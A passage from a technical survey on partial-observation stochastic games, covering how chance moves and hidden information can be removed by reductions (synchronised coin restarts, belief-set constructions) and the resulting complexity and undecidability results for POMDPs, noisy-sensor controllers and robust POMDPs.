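As in the fair-coin construction for full observation, a state only has to record the number of tosses and which interval endpoint the digits so far match. Unlike in that construction, once the result is settled, the state must record it until the remaining tosses are over.

A draw among r successors has r interval ends to compare with and r + 1 possible results, counting a restart. So it needs at most k(2r + 1) coin states, and the hidden-move gadget turns each into three states. The number k is at most the number of binary digits of n, which is at most the total number of binary digits in the denominators. Euclid's algorithm finds n quickly, so the whole reduction takes polynomial time.

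For small n, the published gadget can have fewer states. The draw from s₁ needs ten coin states, which become 30 states with 60 transitions, while the published gadget has 13 states and 156 transitions. The difference is much larger in the ten-prime game. There k = 33, since 2^32 is about 4.29 billion and 2^33 is about 8.59 billion. An attempt succeeds with probability about 0.753, and each of the ten draws needs at most 165 coin states, or 495 states after the gadget.

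New denominators also have a smaller effect. In the game with n = 100, adding a probability of 1/3 tripled every list, but it only raises k from 7 to 9.

### Why the thresholds stay the same

The threshold proof for simultaneous moves carries over, but it must now also account for what the players can learn from the draws. Player 1 can use any strategy from the original game in the new one, picking her bits uniformly at random. Player 2 may see the tosses and count the restarts, but this doesn't help him, because once he knows the successor, he learns nothing more from them about the state of play.

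Suppose she has a strategy that guarantees η in the new game and wants to copy it in the original. The strategy may depend on her own bits and on the number of restarts, which don't exist in the original, so she simulates a draw privately after each round. She chooses her bits as the strategy prescribes and lets each attempt fail with probability 1 − n/2^k. This probability is the same for every chance state, so she doesn't need to know which one the game was in. With the older fair-coin construction, she would need to know whether the draw came from s₁ or s₂.

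If player 2 picks his bits uniformly at random in the new game, the coins are fair and independent of player 1's bits, so her invented record has the same distribution as the real one. A player who remembers her whole record can always replace private draws of this kind with an ordinary randomised strategy. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the same argument works for games where neither player sees the whole state.

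The number of restarts is a random signal that both players see. In a zero-sum game, this signal helps a player no more than a private coin toss would, because the opponent can ignore it. In a game with common interests, it could help the players coordinate.

As long as one player picks bits evenly, each attempt fails with probability below 1/2, because n is more than half of 2^k. Endless restarts therefore again have probability 0. For a parity objective, each coin state can have the same number as the state where the draw began.

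Every exponential entry in the table of published costs therefore becomes polynomial. Hardness results for games with chance also carry over in full to deterministic games with the same kind of observation, whatever probabilities the hardness proofs use.

### Precedents in probabilistic automata

Both parts of the construction have precedents in work on probabilistic automata, which read a sequence of letters and change state at random. Finding a good sequence amounts to solving a POMDP whose player sees nothing. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) describes how to reduce all chance moves to fair coin tosses when every denominator is a power of two. Dummy letters after each real letter leave time for the tosses, so every draw has the same length.

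*Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2017) uses restarts with equal probability to simulate a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability λ. The automaton tosses the biased coin twice and succeeds if the tosses differ, since heads followed by tails is as likely as tails followed by heads. If the tosses agree, it tries again. All transitions use the same biased coin, so they all fail with the same probability.

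But the player doesn't see whether an attempt has succeeded. She has to decide beforehand how many attempts to allow, and she loses if she moves on too early. With λ = 1/3, an attempt succeeds with probability 4/9, and ten attempts all fail with probability (5/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.003. She can make this probability as small as she likes by allowing more attempts, but it never reaches zero. The construction therefore preserves the value, but a player who could guarantee winning with probability 1 in the original game may only be able to get arbitrarily close to 1 in the new one. Visible labels solve this problem because she always knows when a draw has ended.

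### Padding the lists when the exact odds don't matter

There is a much simpler polynomial reduction for questions whose answer depends only on which transitions are possible, because we can change the probabilities before removing chance. We repeat entries in the chance states' successor lists until every list is as long as the longest one. This length is at most the number of states in the game, and the published gadget can use it in place of n. Lists of length two are enough for s₁ and s₂, or for the ten-prime game.

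When player 2 sees everything, padding gives the right answer to whether player 1 can reach a target with probability 1. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) report in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* that if she can do this, she can do it with a finite-memory strategy. Once she fixes such a strategy, player 2 faces a finite Markov decision process. He can avoid the target with positive probability only if he can reach, without passing through the target, a set of states where he can avoid it forever. This depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. A finite-memory strategy that wins for one choice of non-zero probabilities therefore wins for all of them.

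The same holds for visiting a target infinitely often with probability 1. This Büchi question becomes a reachability question if each visit to the target ends the game in a win with probability 1/2. If play keeps returning to the target, it eventually wins with probability 1. *Alternating Tree Automata with Qualitative Semantics* (Berthon, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2020) uses this reduction for games where both players see everything. It also uses the fact that the exact probabilities don't matter to show that the Büchi problem for probabilistic automata is still EXPTIME-hard when every random choice is a fair coin toss.

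### Where padding gives the wrong answer

With unlimited memory, exact probabilities can matter even when the question is only whether player 1 wins with probability 1 or with positive probability. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009) gives an example with two actions, a and b. The player has to play b infinitely often, but she loses if she plays it unprepared. Each a has probability 1 − λ of preparing her, and she then stays prepared until she next plays b. She can't see whether she is prepared.

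If she plays *a* kᵢ times before the i-th *b*, she survives forever with probability (1 − λ^k₁)(1 − λ^k₂)(1 − λ^k₃)… . This is positive exactly when the sum of the numbers λ^kᵢ is finite. Let kᵢ be the number of binary digits of i. For λ = 1/2, the terms are at least 1/(2i), so their sum is infinite and she loses with probability 1. For λ = 1/4, the terms are below 1/i², so their sum is finite and she wins with positive probability. Whether this plan works therefore depends on λ, though in this game she could choose kᵢ = i, which works for both values.

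In an example that Fijalkow and colleagues adapted from earlier work, the odds change what any plan can achieve. The player again sees nothing, and she starts in state c:

| State | Start | Wait | Finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c | L or R, with probability 1/2 each | c | c |
| L | L | L with probability x, otherwise c | success |
| R | R | R with probability y, otherwise c | failure |

If she starts, waits n times and finishes, she reaches success with probability xⁿ/2 and failure with probability yⁿ/2. Otherwise she returns to c and can repeat the sequence until she has almost certainly reached one or the other. Her chance of success approaches xⁿ/(xⁿ + yⁿ). For x = 2/3 and y = 1/3 this is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1), which is above 0.999 for n = 10 and tends to 1 as n grows, so the value is 1.

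In both L and R, padding gives the two possible results of waiting a probability of 1/2 each. She then succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever she does, so the value falls to 1/2.

A construction by Berthon and colleagues turns this into a coBüchi question. The player now makes infinitely many attempts. A further action ends an attempt and returns her to c, passing through a bad state unless the attempt succeeded. She wins if she visits bad states only finitely often. To stop her from winning by never ending an attempt, she is instead placed in a separate bad state at the outset with probability 1/2, without being told. Each time she tries to end an attempt there, she moves to a safe state with probability 1/2.

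With x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, she can wait n times per repetition in her n-th attempt, and repeat often enough that the attempt is still undecided with probability at most 1/2ⁿ. The attempt then fails with probability below 2/2ⁿ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many attempts fail and she wins. After padding, each attempt fails with probability at least 1/2, independently of the others, so infinitely many fail and the answer changes from the correct "yes" to "no". The coin tosses with synchronised restarts keep the probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3, so they preserve the answer.

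Her winning strategy needs unlimited memory because n has to keep growing. With finite memory, the probability that an attempt fails could not tend to 0, so she would visit bad states infinitely often, whatever the non-zero odds were.

Fijalkow and colleagues prove that no algorithm can distinguish automata that have value 1 for every choice of the non-zero probabilities from automata that have it for none. Padding is harmless in both groups, so this sensitivity to the odds isn't what makes such questions undecidable.

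## Removing partial observation itself: the subset construction

In a deterministic game with partial observation, at least one player still cannot see the current state. In 1979, John Reif showed how to turn such a game into one with full observation, whose positions record what player 1 knows about the current state instead of the state itself. Chatterjee and colleagues extended his proof in 2007 from safety objectives to every objective whose outcome player 1 can observe. This subset construction can make a game exponentially larger, and no polynomial reduction can replace it.

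### From states to belief sets

Player 1's belief set consists of the states the game could be in, given her past observations and actions. To update it, she needs only her latest action and observation. If her belief set is B and she plays a and then observes o, her new belief set consists of the states in o that a can lead to from some state in B.

In the new game, every position is a belief set that both players see. Player 1 picks an action, player 2 picks one of the observations that could follow, and together these determine the next belief set.

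Consider a game with four states, numbered 1 to 4, that look the same to player 1, and two visible final states, "win" and "loss". Player 2 secretly picks the starting state from the four. In every round, player 1 then has three actions:

| State | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | loss |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | loss |
| 3 | 2 or 4, as player 2 chooses | 3 | win |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | loss |

Her first belief set is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Action a can only lead to 2 or 4, so it leaves her with {2, 4}. Action b leads from both of these to 3. After two moves she knows the exact state, though she has observed nothing new, and she wins by playing c. These are all the ways to play a and b twice:

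| First move | Then a | Then b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, giving {2, 4} | {2, 4} | {3} |
| b, giving {1, 3} | {2, 4} | {1, 3} |

If player 1 plays c with belief set {1, 3}, play goes to "loss" from state 1 and to "win" from state 3. She can tell "loss" and "win" apart, so the new game has two possible next positions, {loss} and {win}, and player 2 picks {loss}. His choice represents the plays in which the hidden state was 1.

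The six states have 63 non-empty subsets. All states in a belief set must look the same, which leaves 17 subsets, and only six of those can occur in play. The colouring procedure for full-observation reachability solves the new game by colouring {win}, then {3}, then {2, 4}, and finally {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 3}.

A game with |S| states can have almost 2^|S| belief sets, but an algorithm doesn't have to list them all. If player 1 can win with some belief set, she can also win with any nonempty subset of it, because extra knowledge does no harm. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues therefore stores only the largest winning sets. In the example, {1, 2, 3, 4} stands for all 15 sets of hidden states. This often saves a lot of work, but the worst case is still exponential.

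### Why both games have the same winner

The construction preserves whether player 1 can win surely, meaning in every play her strategy allows. If she can do so in the new game, she can also win the original by keeping track of her belief set and making the same moves. The true state always lies in her belief set and gives the same observation, so the play meets the objective in both games or in neither. For a parity objective, this requires all states with the same observation to carry the same number. Otherwise a belief set doesn't determine the number, and a more complicated construction is needed.

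For the converse, suppose player 1 wins every play of the original game with a strategy σ, but the same moves in the new game allow a losing play B₀, B₁, B₂, …. Every state in a belief set has a predecessor in the previous one, so for every k the original game has a k-step play that follows σ and passes through B₀, …, Bₖ. These finite plays form an infinite, finitely branching tree, which has an infinite branch by König's lemma. This branch is a play of the original game that follows σ and gives the same observations as the losing play, so it also loses, which contradicts the assumption. Reif didn't need this step, because a finite play is enough to violate a safety objective.

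What player 2 observes makes no difference here, because if a pure strategy isn't surely winning, he can beat it just by counting rounds. Chance makes no difference either. A surely winning strategy must win whatever the draws are, so we can let player 2 choose the outcome of every draw.

### An exponential cost that no reduction avoids

A small game can require a huge number of belief sets. Suppose player 2 secretly picks one of ten loops, whose lengths are the first ten primes, 2 through 29, and play starts in the first state of that loop. Player 1 sees nothing. In every round she can wait, which moves play one step along the loop, or stop, which wins only in the loop's last state. To be certain of winning, she must stop when play would be in the last state whichever loop player 2 picked, which first happens after 6,469,693,229 moves. Her belief set is different after each move, so the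 129 hidden states give more than six billion belief sets.

Simple arithmetic solves this game, but no such shortcut works for all games. Deciding whether player 1 can surely reach a target is EXPTIME-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm. Therefore no polynomial-time reduction that preserves the winner can lead to games solvable in polynomial time. This rules out a reduction to turn-based games with full observation, which are now in P even with chance moves and parity objectives.

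The exponential blow-up from removing chance was only an upper bound for one construction, and coin tosses with synchronised restarts avoid it. No construction can avoid the blow-up from removing partial observation. The argument for this is weaker if the new game has simultaneous moves and the question is whether its value reaches a threshold. That problem is in PSPACE, so a polynomial reduction to it would make PSPACE equal to EXPTIME, which is unlikely but has not been ruled out.

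### The hardness proof

The proof uses alternating Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. In an alternating machine, two opposing players choose the steps, and the first player tries to make the machine reach an accepting state. Deciding whether she can force this is EXPTIME-hard when the tape has polynomially many cells.

A game of polynomial size can't store the tape in its states, because 100 cells with three possible symbols each already have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible contents. Reif's solution, which Chatterjee and colleagues work out in full, is to make player 1 remember the tape:

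1. At the start, player 2 secretly picks one cell. The game keeps track of the symbol in this cell and of no other.
2. Whenever the head moves to a cell, player 1 announces the symbol there. The players then choose the machine's steps as before.
3. If she gives the wrong symbol for the secret cell, she loses at once. If the machine accepts, she wins.

With 100 cells, there are only 300 combinations of a secret cell and its symbol. Player 1 doesn't know which cell player 2 picked, so she has to announce every symbol correctly. She can work them out because she has seen every step of the machine. She therefore has a surely winning strategy exactly when the first player can force the machine to accept.

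Randomising doesn't help player 1. If she lies with positive probability, she lies about some particular cell with positive probability, and player 2 can pick that cell. The same game therefore also gives a proof that deciding whether she can win with probability 1 is EXPTIME-hard. The game has no chance moves, so the result applies directly to deterministic games.

### Randomised strategies

The subset construction can give the wrong answer for winning with probability 1. In the six-state game, player 1 has to guess between s₂ and s₂′, and guessing evenly at random takes her to s₄ with probability 1. The construction merges these two states into the position {s₂, s₂′}. Player 2 can choose the next observation after she picks an action, and he always chooses the one for a wrong guess. She loses the new game even if she randomises, because there is no longer a hidden state for her guess to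 match.

Chatterjee and colleagues correct this by making each position a pair of a belief set and the true state, which belongs to that set. Player 1 must choose actions with the same probabilities in all pairs that share a belief set. There are at most |S| × 2^|S| pairs. From a winning pair, she chooses uniformly at random among all actions that are certain to keep her in winning pairs. At least one of these actions brings play closer to the target. With m actions and z winning pairs, she therefore reaches the target within z rounds with probability at least 1/m^z. She can repeat this until she succeeds, so she wins with probability 1.

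Player 1 needs to remember only her belief set. Deciding whether she can win is EXPTIME-complete for reachability and Büchi objectives, provided player 2 sees everything and player 1 sees the results of her own random draws.

### Pure strategies and the limits of belief sets

If player 1 has to use pure strategies in a game with chance, her belief set may not be enough to choose her actions. Chatterjee and Doyen prove this with a game similar to the following simpler one. Player 2 secretly picks state u or v, and play stays there until player 1 reaches a visible target. In u, action a reaches the target with probability 1/2 and action b does nothing. In v, b reaches the target with probability 1/2 and a does nothing.

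Until player 1 wins, her belief set is always {u, v}. A pure strategy based only on her belief set must repeat the same action forever, so player 2 picks the state where that action does nothing. If she alternates between a and b instead, the probability that she still hasn't won after 2k moves is at most 2^−k, so she wins with probability 1.

The belief set is not enough because it records which states are possible but not how likely they are. When action a fails, u becomes less likely but remains possible. If a always succeeded in u, its failure would reduce the belief set to {v}, and she would know to play b.

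Chatterjee and Doyen add a second set to each position. It contains the states from which player 1 still owes a possible route to the target. With each action, she names the chance outcomes that she is relying on, and states whose route has reached the target drop out of the set. When it is empty, it starts again with the whole belief set. In the example, the positions are:

| Belief set | Still owed | Her action |
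| --- | --- | --- |
| {u, v} | u and v | a, relying on success from u |
| {u, v} | v | b, relying on success from v |
| {u, v} | nothing | either, and the second set starts again |

Player 1 wins the new game if the second set becomes empty infinitely often. This is a Büchi game with full observation and no chance. It has at most 3^|S| positions, because each state is outside both sets, in the first only, or in both. If she can win it, the second set stays non-empty for at most 3^|S| rounds in a row. Each time it empties, the outcomes she relied on had at least some fixed positive probability, so in the original game she eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

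A single exponential reduction therefore removes both chance and partial observation. It preserves whether player 1 can win with probability 1 using a pure strategy, but not the value of the game. A variant handles winning with positive probability. Both questions are EXPTIME-complete for reachability when player 2 sees everything, and exponential memory is sufficient and sometimes necessary for a winning strategy.

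Belief sets can also be insufficient when player 1 can't see the target. *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (Carayol, Löding and Serre, 2015) describes a game where she acts alone and can't tell some target states from ordinary ones. Playing a three times and then b always takes her through a target, but a pure strategy based only on belief sets succeeds with probability 1/2. The belief set shows where play could be now, but not whether it has already visited a target.

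### An opponent who sees more than she does

Suppose player 2 can distinguish all the states that player 1 can, and some others, but not every state. Carayol and colleagues handle this case by first replacing the states with player 2's belief sets. Player 2 sees every position of the resulting game, so an exponential-time algorithm for games with a fully informed opponent then applies. But this game can be exponentially larger than the original, so the running time is doubly exponential.

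They also prove that deciding whether player 1 can reach a target with probability 1, or with positive probability, is 2EXPTIME-hard in these games. The proof simulates a machine whose tape has 2^n cells. Player 1 has to describe the whole tape after every step, including each cell's n-bit address. Player 2 can secretly mark a cell and claim that she will update it wrongly in the next description. In that description, he points to the cell he means, and the game checks her symbol.

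Player 2 might cheat by pointing to a different cell, and the game can't store a whole address without becoming exponentially large. So chance picks one bit of the marked address, which neither player sees, and the game checks only that bit. If player 2 points to the wrong cell, the check catches him with probability at least 1/n, in which case player 1 wins. For n = 20, the tape has more than a million cells, and the check catches each false claim with probability at least 1/20. If he keeps making false claims, it eventually catches him with probability 1.

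This result implies that, if players must use pure strategies, no polynomial-time reduction can remove chance from two-sided games and preserve whether player 1 wins. In a game without chance, a pure strategy for player 1 that wins with probability 1, or even with positive probability, must win every play, because player 2 could follow any losing play by counting rounds. Deciding whether player 1 has such a strategy takes only exponential time, whatever the players see. With chance, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, even if player 2 is better informed than player 1. A polynomial-time reduction would therefore put every 2EXPTIME problem in EXPTIME, but some are provably outside it. The polynomial reduction with synchronised restarts works only because the players can randomise.

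### When the informed player is trying to win

Now suppose player 1 sees everything and player 2 has the partial view. If player 1 can reach a target with probability 1, or with positive probability, she can do so with a randomised strategy that needs no memory. Chatterjee and Doyen show that with a pure strategy she may need a non-elementary amount of memory, meaning an amount that outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^n)).

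Player 1 needs this memory because she has to be unpredictable without randomising. She can do this by using events that player 2 doesn't see. If chance sends play through L or R and he can't tell which, she can play a after L and b after R. He then can't predict her action, even if he knows her strategy.

But each of his guesses can eliminate half of these hidden histories. Suppose he has to guess her action n times in a row, and one correct guess stops her. For n = 3, she needs eight histories that look the same to him. She plays a after four of them and b after the other four, so whichever action he guesses, he is wrong after four. She splits the remaining histories the same way, which leaves two after his second guess and one after his third. In one of Chatterjee and Doyen's games, she first waits for n hidden chance moves and remembers their results, which takes 2^n memory values.

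Longer preparation leads to non-elementary growth. The number of histories that look alike to player 2 and end in a certain state works as a counter. Chatterjee and Doyen build games with n such counters, which player 1 has to fill one after another, starting with the last. Each time she adds 1 to a counter, all the counters with higher numbers are halved. If she has to raise one counter to k, the next higher one must therefore start with at least k × 2^k to have k left. The final step halves every counter once more, so the first has to reach 2:

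| Counter | Value it must reach |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 × 2² = 8 |
| 3 | 8 × 2⁸ = 2,048 |
| 4 | 2,048 × 2^2,048, a number with 620 digits |

Having more information than her opponent lets the player win from more states, but her winning strategies can need far more memory, though still a finite amount. Once a counter is large enough, its exact value stops mattering, because she has enough hidden histories to imitate a randomised strategy for as long as necessary. This gives an algorithm, although its running time is also non-elementary.

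These results refuted Gripon and Serre's 2009 claim that belief sets are enough to win two-sided reachability games with probability 1, even if players randomise without seeing which action they drew. The claim implied that exponential memory suffices, but Chatterjee and Doyen gave polynomial-time reductions in both directions between this problem and the one for pure strategies, so non-elementary memory may be necessary here too. They also corrected a remark in the 2007 paper, which had said without proof that belief sets suffice in one-sided games when players don't see which action they drew. The problem is still EXPTIME-complete if player 2 sees everything, but the strategies need more than the belief set.

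### Randomised strategies when neither player sees everything

If players see their own draws, two-sided reachability games are easier to solve. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2018), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, prove that exactly one of three things is true of every such game:

- player 1 can reach the target with probability 1;
- player 2 can surely keep play away from the target;
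- each player has a strategy that succeeds with positive probability, whatever the other does.

The six-state game is an example of the first case, and the coin game with opaque boxes is an example of the third.

In the test for the second case, player 1 mixes evenly over all her actions in every round. If any strategy gives her a positive probability of winning against every opponent, this one does. Player 2 can be sure of stopping her only if he can keep target states out of his own belief set forever. A search through his belief sets decides this in exponential time. If he sees everything, each of his belief sets contains a single state, and the search takes polynomial time.

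Testing whether player 1 can win with probability 1 is harder. Until she reaches the target, her belief set must never contain a state from which player 2 can surely keep her away. The algorithm of Bertrand and colleagues starts with a list of the belief sets that contain such a state. Avoiding them limits her actions, which may give player 2 a positive chance of keeping her from the target when she starts from other belief sets. The algorithm adds those to the list and repeats the search until the list stops growing.

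Each search has to account for what player 2 knows about both the state and her belief set. With five states, there are at most 5 × 2⁵ = 160 pairs of a state and a belief set, and 2^160 ≈ 10⁴⁸ sets of such pairs. The algorithm therefore takes doubly exponential time. In their survey, Chatterjee and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert with a matching lower bound, which makes the problem 2EXPTIME-complete. Because these players can randomise, the reduction with synchronised restarts extends the lower bound to two-sided games without chance.

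### Complexity by observation, strategy and objective

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether player 1 can win with probability 1 in a game with chance moves. The first row is for turn-based games, and players who randomise see their own draws. The undecidable cases are undecidable even if only one player has any choices. Those in which player 2 sees everything become decidable if player 1 may use only finite memory.

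| She sees | He sees | Her strategies | Safety | Reachability or Büchi | coBüchi or parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| everything | everything | pure or randomised | P | P | P |
| part | everything | pure or randomised | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| part | more than she does, but not everything | pure | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| everything | part | pure | P | decidable in non-elementary time | undecidable |
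| part | part | randomised | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| part | part | pure | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard; Carayol and colleagues leave decidability open | undecidable |

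## One decision-maker with partial observation: why an opponent is needed

In a POMDP, player 1 sees only part of the state and plays only against chance. The reductions that remove chance from games with partial observation all use player 2's choices, and no such reduction can work without them, because a POMDP with only deterministic moves has value 0 or 1 in every state. The coin game with opaque boxes becomes a POMDP with value 2/3 if player 2 must always aim left.

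### Randomising does not help a lone player

In a game, player 1 randomises so that her opponent can't predict her, but a POMDP has no opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that for every randomised strategy in a POMDP, some pure strategy meets the objective with at least the same probability.

The proof moves all of her random choices to the start. Suppose she has two actions, a and b, and a randomised strategy σ. Before play begins, she draws numbers x₀, x₁, x₂, … independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At step t, her record determines the probability p that σ assigns to a. She plays a if xₜ ≤ p, which happens with probability p, and b otherwise. Once she has drawn the sequence x, her record alone determines each action, so she is following a pure strategy σₓ.

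A second, independent sequence y can settle the chance moves in the same way, and x and y together determine the whole play. Fubini's theorem then allows us to average over y first and over x afterwards:

Pr(σ) = the average of Pr(σₓ) over all sequences x.

The numbers in an average can't all lie below it, so some σₓ does at least as well as σ. For example, if the coin is in the left box with probability 2/3 and she opens that box with probability q, she wins with probability 2q/3 + (1 − q)/3. This is a weighted average of 2/3 and 1/3, the winning probabilities of the two pure strategies, so q = 1 is best.

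The argument works for every Borel objective, even with countably many states. Besides preserving the value, it shows that if σ wins with probability 1, so does almost every σₓ, and that if σ wins with positive probability, so does at least one σₓ.

Against an opponent, the same average holds for each of his strategies, but the pure strategy that does at least as well as σ may depend on what he does. Suppose player 2 simply puts the coin in a box of his choice. Player 1's probabilities of winning are:

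| | Coin on the left | Coin on the right | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She opens left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| She opens right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She mixes evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row is the average of the rows above it in the first two columns. In the third column it is higher than that average, because the two pure strategies fail against different placements.

### A POMDP without chance is a path search

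If a POMDP has no chance moves, a pure strategy produces exactly one play from a given state. Randomising can't help, so the value is 1 if some play meets the objective and 0 otherwise. Partial observation doesn't matter, because the player knows the starting state and can work out every later state from her own actions. To win, she only has to find a path in the graph that meets the objective, which takes polynomial time even for parity objectives.

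This also limits reductions that preserve only the answer to a single question. In turn-based games with full observation, the 2003 gadget removes chance in polynomial time and preserves whether player 1 can win with probability 1. No polynomial-time reduction can do this for POMDPs without adding an opponent, because deciding whether a target can be reached with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs but solvable in polynomial time for graphs. No computable reduction can preserve whether player 1 can reach the target with probability at least 3/4, because that question is undecidable for POMDPs and a reduction to path search would decide it.

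Chatterjee and colleagues find that, in all the classes they study, chance can be removed exactly where randomised strategies can do better than pure ones. In POMDPs, ordinary Markov decision processes and full-observation turn-based games, randomised strategies do no better than pure ones and chance cannot be removed.

### Adding an opponent

The hidden-move gadget turns a POMDP into a one-sided turn-based game without chance. The new player 2 sees everything but only picks the hidden number i at each former chance state, before player 1 picks j. In the coin game where the aim is always left, the value stays at 2/3.

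The two numbers have to come from different players. If player 1 picked both, she would know where the coin was and win every time. If player 2 picked both, he could put the coin wherever he liked, and player 1 could guarantee only 1/2.

The opponent also gives player 1 a reason to randomise. In the POMDP, always opening the left box is enough, but in the new game she must also pick j uniformly at random. If her strategy is pure, player 2 can choose the outcome of every former chance move. Player 1 therefore has a winning pure strategy in the new game exactly when she can win the POMDP surely, that is, whatever the draws are.

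### From automata to deterministic games

The same steps carry undecidability from probabilistic automata to games without chance. In the version that matters here, a probabilistic Büchi automaton accepts an infinite word if it visits certain states infinitely often with positive probability. In 2008, Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved that no algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts any word at all. They proved the same for coBüchi automata that must accept with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues extend both results as follows:

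1. If the letters become actions and all states look the same, the automaton becomes a POMDP. A pure strategy is now an infinite word, so no algorithm can decide whether a pure strategy wins.
2. By the averaging argument, a randomised strategy wins only if some pure strategy does. The question therefore remains undecidable when player 1 may randomise.
3. A POMDP is a one-sided turn-based game with chance, so the question is undecidable for those games too.
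4. The hidden-move gadget removes chance and preserves every threshold, including "at least 1" and "more than 0".

The second step is necessary because the gadget preserves thresholds only when the players may randomise. If the result for POMDPs covered only pure strategies, it would not carry over to deterministic games.

The last step, as published, can take exponential time, but this does not affect the result, because any reduction that always terminates preserves undecidability. Using the polynomial reduction with synchronised restarts would not prove anything stronger.

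The undecidability holds even if player 1 can always see whether play is in the target set. Swapping the two objectives makes the questions decidable. Deciding whether she can win a Büchi objective with probability 1, or a coBüchi objective with positive probability, is EXPTIME-complete for both POMDPs and one-sided games.

With pure strategies, the same questions about deterministic games are only EXPTIME-complete. A winning strategy must then win every play, so the exact probabilities in the original POMDP no longer matter.

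### Controllers with noisy sensors

Some models that look quite different from these games also have a built-in opponent. So far, a player's observations have been incomplete but correct, but a real sensor can also be wrong. *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar, 2012) studies a controller that receives a randomly corrupted reading of the entire state at every step. For example, if the state consists of several bits, each bit of the reading may be flipped with a known probability.

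The environment acts as the opponent. It knows the true state and sees the controller's action before it responds. In one of the two versions, it also sees the controller's readings.

The translation of such a game into one with partial observation pairs each true state with each possible reading. Player 1 sees only the reading. In the one-sided version, Player 2 sees both parts of the pair, and in the two-sided version, only the true state. Additional states store the controller's action until the environment has moved. The translation is polynomial. For example, a game with 100 states and five controller actions becomes one with 100² × (1 + 5) = 60,000 states. The new game still has chance moves, which now also produce the sensor errors. Synchronised restarts can remove these chance moves too, so hidden moves can replace sensor noise.

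In the other direction, the paper translates only POMDPs. The sensor returns a state chosen uniformly at random from all those that look the same to the player. With opaque boxes, it reports "left" or "right" with probability 1/2 each, wherever the coin is, so she learns nothing from the report about the coin's location. The readings give her random numbers, but by the averaging argument these don't help a lone player.

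The upper bounds therefore come from partial-observation games and the lower bounds from POMDPs. They match if the environment sees the readings, but some gaps remain if it doesn't:

| Objective | Win with probability 1, readings seen | Win with probability 1, readings not seen | Win with positive probability, readings seen | Win with positive probability, readings not seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
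| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-hard, in 2EXPTIME |
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-hard, in 2EXPTIME | P-complete | P-hard, in EXPTIME |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-hard, in 2EXPTIME | undecidable | undecidable |
| coBüchi | undecidable | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-hard, in 2EXPTIME |
| Parity | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

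### POMDPs with uncertain probabilities

Transition probabilities estimated from data are only approximate. A robust POMDP therefore gives a set of possible distributions for each state and action, and the environment is again the opponent. After the player acts, the environment picks a distribution from the set, and it may pick a different one next time. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) show in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that these models are equivalent to partial-observation games for all parity objectives. They assume that each set is a polytope given by a list of its corners, and that the environment can choose independently for each state and action.

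Suppose we know only that the coin lands in the left box with probability between 0.6 and 0.7. The set of possible probabilities has two corners, 0.6 and 0.7. In the corresponding game, player 2 picks a corner and chance draws the box with those odds. Player 2 can produce any probability in the range by mixing the corners, and an even mix gives 0.65. If player 1 always opens the left box, player 2 picks 0.6. The game needs only one extra state for each state and action, so its size is linear in the size of the robust POMDP, including the lists of corners.

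The translation from games to robust POMDPs is also linear. Each state of player 2 becomes a state where player 1 has only a dummy action, and the distributions that player 2's actions lead to become the corners of the uncertainty set.

Combined with the hidden-move gadget, this translation turns a POMDP whose probabilities are all known into a robust POMDP with no known probabilities. The gadget first gives a one-sided deterministic game, which the translation then turns into a robust POMDP where every corner is a single next state. At the added states, the player knows only which next states are possible, not how likely each one is, but the value stays the same.

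An environment with a partial view has slightly more power than an ordinary player 2. It picks a table of distributions, with one entry for each state that looks the same to it. The entry for the true state then applies. An ordinary player would have to act the same way in all those states. Latha and colleagues account for this difference by letting player 2 fill in the table one entry at a time, while the game stores only the entry for the true state. They pad all tables to the same length because player 1 could otherwise learn something by counting steps.

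The complexity results for games then carry over. If the environment sees every state, deciding whether the player can win with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete for safety, reachability and Büchi objectives, and undecidable for coBüchi and parity. Deciding whether the value is at least a given number is undecidable for all these objectives. If the environment has a partial view, the problem of winning with probability 1 remains open for reachability and Büchi. It is also open for two-sided games between players who, as in this model, don't see which actions they drew.

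With full observation on both sides, robust Markov decision processes correspond to turn-based stochastic games. In August 2026, Latha and colleagues listed the parity problems for these processes in NP ∩ coNP. In November, Lu and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm, which puts the problems in P.

### Rewards and risk

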